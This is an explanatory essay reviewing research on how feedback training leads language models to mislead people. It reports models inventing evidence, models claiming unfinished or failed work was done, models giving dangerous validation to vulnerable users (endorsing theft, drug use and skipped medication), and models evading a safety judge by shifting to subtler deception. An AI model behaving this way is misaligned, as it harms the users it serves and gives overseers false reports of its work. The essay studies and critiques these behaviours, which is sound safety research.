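| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's main result is that people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points for QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 for APPS. Carelessness doesn't explain the increases, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

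Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version invented more plausible evidence, such as economic statistics that left an evaluator confident in a wrong answer. Its arguments were also less likely to contradict themselves. On APPS, training made incorrect programs more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

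Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training. If they are right, it would be strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who check them.

### The missing stories

That claim is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the experiment's code while trying to build on it, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-wrote the flight-booking study. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly the incentive affects models in normal training on annotator feedback.

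During the QuALITY training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument without any of the story, although the human evaluators in the final study had the whole passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its reward could depend only on how good its argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

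They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving the full story to both the model and its judge. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the text cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, their criterion for reward hacking, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. That criterion is also narrow. A model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose, and the criterion would miss the main finding of Wen and colleagues, that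 approval rose while accuracy stood still. Only human evaluators could show whether the new models' wrong answers had become more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model that produced the 24.1-point figure, though that model was not given the story either. For APPS, they only inspected the set-up, and found that its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

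The original authors replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that human raters with little time can't check a long article against every answer, and that a reward model without the article reproduces that weakness. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by their description of the behaviour as unintended. But the paper mentions neither limit, and a hurried reader who has the article can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

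The re-examination doesn't change the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after training. A model optimised against a judge that can't check the facts can therefore learn arguments that also persuade people who can, at least when they have three minutes. This is deceptive inflation under severe partial observability. The experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, and 24.1 points is not a usable estimate of its size. The APPS result is more reliable because the model saw most problems in full and its reward measured part of what makes a program correct, but it still rests on one study and a deliberately crude reward.

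In the repaired run, training improved accuracy once the model could find the right answer and the judge could check it. This suggests that concealment through misleading arguments is more likely to be a problem on tasks where either condition fails.

### Rating before and after the consequences

Even a judge who sees everything an assistant did may not know how its advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this form of partial observability with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of three products with their prices and features. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best buy scored 1.

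A customer who rates the assistant right after the conversation is rating the benefit they expect, given what they now believe. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value. The assistant helped form those beliefs, so it can raise the rating by raising the customer's hopes. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a separate simulator of outcomes that has not seen the conversation. The assistant can affect this value only through what the customer decides to do. The simulator may make mistakes, but the assistant's claims don't influence them, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

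Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses this idea in training. The customer talks to the assistant, makes a choice, learns whether the product met the requirement, and only then gives feedback. Liang and colleagues compared this with immediate feedback, using a larger language model as both customer and judge. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the customers' choices fell below zero. In one case, none of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

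They then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained assistants. Everyone gave a rating after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which Liang and colleagues used as their measure of regret:

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
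|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally. A company that relied on ratings at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, early ratings did not correlate significantly with how good the choice was.

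Hindsight training also slightly reduced sycophancy, while training on immediate feedback slightly increased it, even though both used only shopping conversations. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight training.

Shopping is an easy case, because the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. The consequences of medical or career advice take longer to appear and are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues expect such cases to need more elaborate methods. Hindsight can also be incomplete. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have lost no approval. And because a language model gave the training feedback, the study shows that people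 prefer the resulting assistant, but not that their own delayed ratings would have produced it.

### Overstated work in 2026

Reports from everyday use suggest that deployed models sometimes make unfinished work look finished. Ryan Greenblatt described months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He found that on large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and then reported success, with long lists of what they had done and sometimes rows of check marks.

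In one case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the model told the user the job was done. In another, the user asked the model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Both cases resemble deceptive inflation, since the model's reports made its work look better than it was.

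This is one user's experience, not a measured rate. Greenblatt says he gives models unusually long and difficult tasks with little supervision, which probably makes the problem more common. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. Judging only from public documents, he guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was somewhat but not hugely better behaved.

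Greenblatt thinks the models seek apparent success, probably because training rewarded it on tasks that graders couldn't check well. This would explain why the models tended to skip the parts where a gap would be least obvious. It would also explain why they tended to choose narrow tests that were sure to pass instead of tests of the whole program, which might have exposed a fault.

The same behaviour could instead be a trained reflex. If stopping early and listing achievements earned high scores in training, a model may keep doing both without predicting whether they will please the user. The main evidence for this is that the behaviour persisted when it was plainly unwelcome. Greenblatt told the models to be thorough, gave them a checklist, and let them stop only after they had stated that they had completed it. They sometimes stated this when they had not completed it. Yet when he asked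 whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually answered at once that they had not, which is odd for a system trying to appear successful.

The two readings differ less than they seem to. Greenblatt suspects a jumble of habits and "subconscious" drives more than a single coherent aim. The behaviour's persistence also doesn't rule out that the model is pursuing approval, because it could be trying to satisfy the kind of grader it met in training, whatever the present user wants. A better test would change what the model believes its grader rewards. If it starts to report its failures when it expects credit for doing so, it is pursuing approval. If its reports stay the same, a reflex is more likely.

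Whether the behavior is a reflex or a pursuit of apparent success matters for how developers respond. A check designed to catch a reflex should keep working, since a reflex is fairly predictable, but a model that pursues apparent success may learn to satisfy the check as well. In Greenblatt's own checks, separate AI reviewers caught many of the problems, but they wrongly judged some work to be sound because of how it was written up, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

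## How a model can learn which users to exploit

A hidden error can fool any user, but other weaknesses differ from person to person. One person struggling with gambling may thank an assistant for advising against a lottery ticket, while another may give a thumbs-up only if the assistant approves of buying one. An assistant that treats them alike will disappoint one of them. An assistant that can tell them apart can please both by discouraging the first and encouraging the second, which harms the second.

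In the same study as the failed-booking example, Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback produces this kind of targeting. They call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

### The training loop

All the users in the experiment were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that training never repeated one. In each round, the model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked with these users, giving one reply per conversation in some settings and two in others. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations (the ten in 160 mentioned earlier) counted as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

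An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then updated the model before the next round. KTO suits thumbs-up feedback because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a real user who presses the button has usually seen only one answer. Williams and colleagues would have preferred simulated users who pressed the button themselves, but language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

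### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, users confide a problem such as drinking, theft or overspending, and lean towards giving in to it. In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always fails. In the advice setting, users are undecided about something harmful, such as gambling or skipping their medication. In the political setting, users ask leading questions from a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right position.

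At first, every user was gameable. Ratings rose in all four settings:

| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. It told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was a clever plan, and explained how to do it unnoticed. In the political setting, the model often agreed with users before training, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

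After a failed booking, the model reported success, cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

The advice setting differed from the others because the model's first reply could change what the user did. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to pick the user's decision at random. Users who went ahead always had a good experience, which tended to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to play down the risks, and many more users went ahead. It told one transplant patient that missing a dose of their anti-rejection drug would not make much difference. Ratings in this setting rose by little more than a point because they had started high, so harm can increase greatly even when satisfaction barely changes.

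Some of these habits spread to settings the model had not trained on. A model trained only on advice also lied about bookings and earned an average rating of 7.68 there, close to the 8.28 for the model trained on bookings. A model trained only on therapy conversations earned 9.56 in the political setting. But training on bookings had little effect on ratings in the other three settings.

### Two users in a hundred

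Few people want a therapist to encourage theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Gameable users still rewarded validation of harmful behaviour, but the rest rewarded replies that discouraged it.

Each conversation began with a "memory" of the user, like the notes that some assistants keep between sessions. It listed the person's age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users had traits that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users had traits that implied they made their own decisions.

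Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently from the rest. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, and wanted to stop. His message was the same in both versions. When the memory about Mateo described him as open to feedback, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When it described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

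The ratings show why training favours this. The last column below combines the other two for a population in which 2% of users are gameable:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A model gets the highest overall rating by validating the 2% of users who reward validation and giving everyone else sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would leave the 2% dissatisfied, and validating everyone would do much worse because it would displease the rest. Training can find the highest-rated policy without comparing it to the alternatives, because validation tends to earn a thumbs-up when the memory describes a dependent user and a thumbs-down when it doesn't.

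The model only partly learned to target gameable users. Their ratings rose about half as much as they did when every user was gameable. Gameable users accounted for only 0.04 points of the 0.39-point rise in the overall score, and the rest came from pleasing the other 98% of users. A company that tracked average satisfaction would conclude that the product had improved, which would be true for most users.

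### How well the model must know the user

Critics of the paper argued that the model had not learned to identify vulnerable users, since the researchers had used the memory to tell it who they were. In replies posted under the name micahcarroll, the paper's co-lead author, Micah Carroll, called this a poor design choice that the team had committed to early, but he doubted that it had helped the result. Telling a safety-trained model that someone is gullible should make it more careful with that person. The memory also contained nothing about such users rewarding validation, so the model had to learn that from the ratings.

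Williams and colleagues also ran four variants that did not mention gullibility:

- The memory differed only in the user's favourite colour. Users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not.
- There was no memory, but the opening messages differed fairly clearly. Gameable users tended to look for excuses, while the others were more likely to express shame or a wish to change.
- There was no memory, and the differences between opening messages were subtle.
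- The opening messages were identical, so the model could only tell users apart by how they responded to its first reply.

The model learned harmful behaviour in all four variants. In the first two, it learned faster than when the memory described gullibility, which supports Carroll's view. When the differences between gameable users and other users were subtle, it struggled to separate the groups in a single reply but did better with two replies. It also made many mistakes. In the two hardest variants, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of conversations with other users.

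The variants show that the model doesn't need a label, or even a meaningful cue. But half of the users in them were gameable, and that makes the task much easier than finding 2%. A rough calculation from the ratings above shows how much easier. Suppose the model can either give its original advice or validate the user completely. Validation gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else, so it pays only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds

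5.37 / (5.37 + 4.31) ≈ 55%

When half of users are gameable, a weak cue is enough to pass that threshold, but when only 2% are, the cue must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others. A character trait that appears only in gameable users' memories easily meets this requirement. The cues in the hardest variants probably don't, since the model validated gameable users less than four times as often as others. With 2% gameable users, the same behaviour would lower the model's ratings, so training should discourage it.

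The study shows that a model can target a 2% minority when the cue is very reliable, and that it can use unreliable cues when gameable users are common, but not that it can find a small minority from unreliable cues. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates would probably change with the share of gameable users. A model could also validate only the few users who clearly reveal that they are gameable, or use milder validation, which would lose less reward when the model guessed wrong.

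Real assistants may have better evidence than a single message. As micahcarroll pointed out, an assistant with memory could record that a user is gullible, or record something that tends to accompany gullibility, such as a belief that lottery tickets are a good investment.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

In security research, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker usually plants it, for instance by secretly adding examples to the training data. The model behaves normally in tests because the testers don't know the trigger. Williams and colleagues point out that their model that targets certain users fits this description, although nobody attacked it. The trigger is a trait of the user, and the model learned the behaviour through ordinary optimisation of feedback.

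An unplanned backdoor is in one respect harder to find than a planted one, because nobody, including the developer, knows the trigger. The colour experiment shows that the trigger need not make sense to a person looking for it. But the developer does have records of the conversations that taught the behaviour and the thumbs-up that rewarded them. Outside testers usually don't, and if they tested the model on 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance of missing a minority that makes up 2% of users.

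The comparison also applies to personalisation, which companies offer as a benefit of user feedback. Williams and colleagues suggest that one person's feedback could train a model, deliberately or unknowingly, to behave harmfully only towards someone with that person's profile. Such a model could look just like one with a backdoor from the outside. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if companies train a separate add-on to the model for each user.

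To see whether existing tests would notice anything, the researchers ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when giving feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
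| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The targeted therapy model and the booking model, which routinely lied to its users, scored about the same as the original, and the advice model scored better than before. But in the two models that had learned to validate everyone, scores for sycophancy when answering questions rose by at least half. An early version of the paper called that increase small, which micahcarroll conceded was a mistake.

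Critics also objected that none of these tests measures manipulation, so finding nothing with them proves little. The team replied that it knew of no public test that did, and had chosen the closest available. Carroll predicted that the scores would rise sharply if the test prompts included the character traits of a gameable user. Such a rise would fit the comparison with a backdoor and would mean that the tests fail mainly because they leave out the trigger.

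### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of repair during training, and neither worked reliably.

The first was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour, likely because a model can learn to refuse a dangerous request from a stranger and still validate a dependent user who wants to relapse.

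Training a therapy model with safety data improved its test scores but left it about as harmful to its users as a model trained without that data. It scored 0.06 for sycophancy when answering questions and 0.04 for toxicity, both well below the original model's scores. A developer who relied on those tests would wrongly conclude that the safety data had fixed the problem.

The second repair used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which could veto a conversation before the model trained on it. The researchers tried four versions:

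- The judge received a short instruction to identify harmful replies.
- The judge received a long list of principles covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- The judge used the short instruction, but the vetoed conversations became examples to avoid.

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the third and fourth did not give the advantages of both. The vetoes failed in two different ways.

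In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful replies. The model still became harmful after training only on the borderline conversations that the judge had let through. The more validating replies in those conversations presumably still earned better ratings, so training on them would push the model towards validation in general, beyond anything in the examples. A filter that removes every clearly bad example can therefore still leave a trend that leads to bad behaviour.

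In the booking setting, the model learned to talk users out of booking when the judge vetoed its false confirmations. The simulated users had rated those confirmations highly, but they disliked errors and gave low ratings when the model admitted one. Discouraging the user avoided mentioning the error, got good enough ratings, and passed the judge, so it was among the highest-rated replies left for the model to imitate.

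For example, one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The ticket search failed. Before training, the model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training on user feedback, it invented dates and a price. After training with vetoes, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend. This reply could pass for sensible advice, and it used a doubt the user had already raised. Nothing in it was false, so the user would be unlikely to discover that the search had failed.

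The judge missed this even though its input included the error message and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one might have done better. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) compared the process to whack-a-mole. As long as the feedback rewards manipulation, removing one form lets another take its place, and the forms that survive are those the detector misses.

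An audience member at the talk suggested training a model to recognise gameable users and excluding their feedback. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained model could sometimes identify the traits that made a user vulnerable. Excluding that feedback would remove the incentive to game those users, which the vetoes left in place. It would not help with bookings, where every user is gameable because none of them can see the error.

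### Reasoning that justifies the reward

To see how a trained model explained itself, Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write its reasoning on a private scratchpad before replying. The model had not used a scratchpad in training, so its reasoning had not been directly rewarded or penalized.

The model's reasoning had still changed. In one test, a man who had gone three days without methamphetamine was tempted to use it to get through his shifts. When the model's memory of him included the traits of a gameable user, it wrote that it had a duty to make him feel worthy and hopeful, that the drug was the way to do this, and that it would avoid mentioning the harms. When the memory included other traits, it planned to help him get through the week without the drug.

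To rule out any excuse for recommending the drug, the researchers then wrote a memory in which thousands of doctors were certain that it would kill the user, who had never taken it. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Its output usually treated the doctors as wrong, and in one case stated that the user would die *without* the drug. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the same model answered that it never was.

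Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The model nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's good, even when it was planning to mislead them. It rarely wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness or keeping control over them.

Those rare cases deserve some caution. The model first gave vague reasons, so the researchers wrote a prompt that told it to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. A model pressed this hard may invent a motive. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a written explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. The common pattern is more informative than these exceptions, because anyone who hopes to catch feedback gaming by looking for a plan to win a thumbs-up in a model's reasoning would mostly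 find expressions of concern for the user.

### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harm. The instructions for rating therapy replies stated whether the user wanted validation, those for rating bookings stated that the user disliked errors, and harmful choices in the advice setting always turned out well. In the booking setting, the assistant's instructions stated that users would not learn of an error unless the assistant told them, though they also forbade it from making up ticket details. The study therefore shows what training does if some real people reward such behaviour, but not how many do.

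Williams and colleagues reply that the share of vulnerable users need not be large, given the result with 2%. That is a fair answer where a reliable cue exists, but weaker where the model has to guess. They decided against an experiment on real people because it would have been very expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. Instead, they cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and argued that it probably understated the danger because annotators are harder to game than users. Carroll later helped to show that part of that study rests on faulty training runs, so it now offers less support than when they cited it.

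They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed to the replies, but nobody has shown that it did, and those platforms also offered companionship to people who may already have been vulnerable.

It is also uncertain whether larger models would behave the same way. Harmful behaviour emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2 as well, the largest with 27 billion parameters, which suggests that it was not specific to one model. But all of these models are small compared with commercial assistants. A more capable model might infer more about its users and so find rare targets more easily. It might also start with stronger safety training, and so produce fewer harmful replies for the feedback to reward.

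Critics cited an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which a model very rarely tampered with its own reward, despite training that encouraged it. micahcarroll guessed that tampering was harder to discover in that experiment. A user's rating can rise a little with each slightly warmer reply, so training can gradually move a model from ordinary sympathy to encouragement.

Finally, the conversations were very short. Within one or two replies, a model has little time to do more than adapt to the user. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve.

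## How a system can change what people want over repeated interactions

Over months of use, a system can change its user in ways that make later approval easier to get. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user, Alice, asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction. Constant encouragement to eat well would annoy her, but calming her worries about her health would leave her content with her usual diet. The assistant therefore calms her worries, and Alice ends up sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would have appalled her at the start.

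A traveller with a false booking eventually finds out, but Alice may never realise that anything is wrong. Her rating accurately reflects what she now wants, so checking it against the facts would not reveal a problem.

### Letting the person change

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and one fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change θ as well as s:

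probability of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)
score for the step, as judged from θ = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same step now has several possible scores, one for each state θ the person could be in. Anyone training a system has to choose which θ to use for scoring. If different choices favour different behaviour, picking one is an ethical decision that knowing every score exactly would not settle.

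People also change without AI, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

Influence incentives cover more than the instrumental goals defined by Everitt and colleagues, because they include side effects. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive wherever that behaviour changed people. So an influence incentive doesn't prove that changing the person earns the reward. The definition also requires some version of "doing nothing", which is hard to specify for a news feed that always has to show something.

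### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a single user, Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 when he holds his original views and at +100 when he is a believer. Doing nothing scores 0.

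Suppose Bob scores each step according to his views at that step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, it earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Over one step, influencing Bob loses 100 points. Over two steps it breaks even, and over three or more it gains points. Over ten steps it gains 800, while leaving Bob alone gains none. But the original Bob wanted the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer.

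The best policy changes if a different version of Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores the steps | If Bob starts with his original views | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Keeps him a believer |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even with a single step | Keeps him a believer |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer, and reconverts him if he loses interest |
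| Bob as he is now, counting one step only | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer |

Existing training methods roughly correspond to rows of this table. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning adds up clicks over time, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In RLHF, a rater compares answers after reading them, so the answers may already have influenced the rater. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by the final self and suggest it helps explain sycophancy and deception. RLHF also resembles the one-step objective when it scores one reply at a time. A reward model that learns a user's preferences once and then guides a long period of training is closest to scoring by the initial self.

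These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, for instance that the system can infer the person's cognitive state from its inputs. They also depend on whose judgement determines the reward. If a paid annotator rates a transcript of someone else's conversation, the system's direct incentive is to influence the annotator. When the system is trained on user feedback, the user whose preferences change is also the one who scores it.

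Scoring an assistant by the user's later judgment can correct for false claims, because people often judge best in retrospect. It worked in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, where the assistant's effect on a buyer's tastes couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution. But if an assistant gives advice about religion or a marriage, it may partly shape the person who looks back a year later, and late ratings can't correct for that influence.

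Scoring a system by the preferences a user had at the start can trap the user in those preferences, even though the system gains nothing by changing them. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because a client kept in the same state of mind will express the same preferences again.

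It can also push people away from what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, and he is unhappy at every step from then on.

### Someone who scores everything higher

Defenders of scoring by the current self could accept the result in Bob's case. They could argue that if the scores measure how well his life is going, he is better off as a believer who gains 100 points a day, so the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of different selves share a scale and can meaningfully be added. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Scores learned from human feedback are also too rough to support the comparison, because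 they reflect tiredness, mistakes and passing moods as well as lasting preferences.

In another of their examples, the influence is harder to defend. A person in their ordinary state gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Influence puts them in an altered state, where they give 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influence. In both states, the person prefers that the system do nothing, by 5 points. But a system that keeps influencing them earns 20 points on each step after the first, compared with 5 per step if it always leaves them alone. The highest-scoring policy therefore influences them on every step until the last, when there are no later ratings to raise.

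The extra reward comes entirely from the judge becoming more generous. A comparable change might occur when a chat assistant's user grows fond of it and starts giving a thumbs-up to mediocre answers. The user need not prefer the behaviour that caused this change, either before or after it.

### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy

In Bob's case, influencing him no longer increases the system's reward if the system looks fewer than three steps ahead. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when training reinforces an action. Researchers had disagreed about whether shortening it helps. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating the different effects of a longer horizon.

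Training over a longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes 20 steps, training that counts rewards only 10 steps ahead can't reward the whole plan.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with one possible change in the person, which the system can cause but not undo. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. The initial loss is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds it.

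But a longer horizon can also remove the incentive to mislead users, because the system then counts what it loses later. Clickbait is an example. Suppose an honest headline earns 2 points from a reader who trusts the site, and a misleading one earns 3. After being misled, the reader gives nothing for the next headline and needs one honest story to regain trust. A recommender that counts only the next click picks the misleading headline whenever the reader trusts the site, and averages 1.5 points. One that looks two steps ahead, and replans at each step, stays honest and averages 2. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

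The incentive for one kind of influence can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by a point each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and extending it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

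Real systems can influence people in many ways at once, each over a different length of time. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose developers try to eliminate clickbait by having it maximize reward over a longer period, which then allows it to increase its reward by fostering addiction.

### Systems that look further ahead than intended

A developer may also misjudge how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting the watch time it would bring over the whole session. Each choice was short-sighted in form, since the system took the video with the highest prediction, but the predictions reflected everything the user went on to watch. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of its latest recommender, and the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the best long-horizon policy.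 In practice, inaccurate predictions and changing audiences would weaken the effect. The same argument would apply to an assistant trained one reply at a time on whether the user comes back next week.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted training really produces short-sighted behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the score but the learner acts as though it would not. Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

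| | After cooperating last time | After defecting last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by one point. A recommender might make a similar trade by giving up a click today to make the user easier to please tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

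A basic learning algorithm nearly always passed the test. Learners often failed the test by cooperating when they were tuned with large populations in population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but the selection between copies favoured those that had improved their own circumstances.

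Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Q-learning averaged over these experiences, which made cooperating look better even though defecting earned more after either move.

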